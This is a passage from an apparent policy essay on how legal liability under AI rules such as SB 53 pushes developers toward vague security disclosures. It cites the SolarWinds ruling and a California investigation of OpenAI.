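Liability has a different drawback, which is that lawyers can make a statement safer by removing its content. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York ruled on the American securities regulator's fraud case against SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. He let claims proceed over a detailed security statement on the company's website, which described its passwords and access controls. He dismissed claims over general assurances in press releases and blog posts, ruling that investors couldn't reasonably rely on them. The regulator dropped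 the rest of the case in November 2025, but lawyers could still see from the ruling that the detailed statement had created the greater legal risk.

SB 53 creates a similar incentive. One lapse can break a developer's promise of two-person approval for every copy of its weights, but would hardly break a promise of "appropriate" controls. Fear of a fine may also lead well-secured companies to hedge. In the example at the start of this section, a penalty for lying and carelessness raised the share of yes answers that came from well-secured companies to 68%. If 15 of the 95 well-secured companies then answered "partly" on legal advice, that share would fall to 64%.

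Regulators can limit the damage by writing the questions themselves, so that the company can't choose wording that suits it, but they may still learn little. Bonta opened his investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. According to The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, he describes the response in his complaint as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The European Commission can fine a company for an incomplete reply as well as a false one, and it may need to penalize incomplete replies more often.
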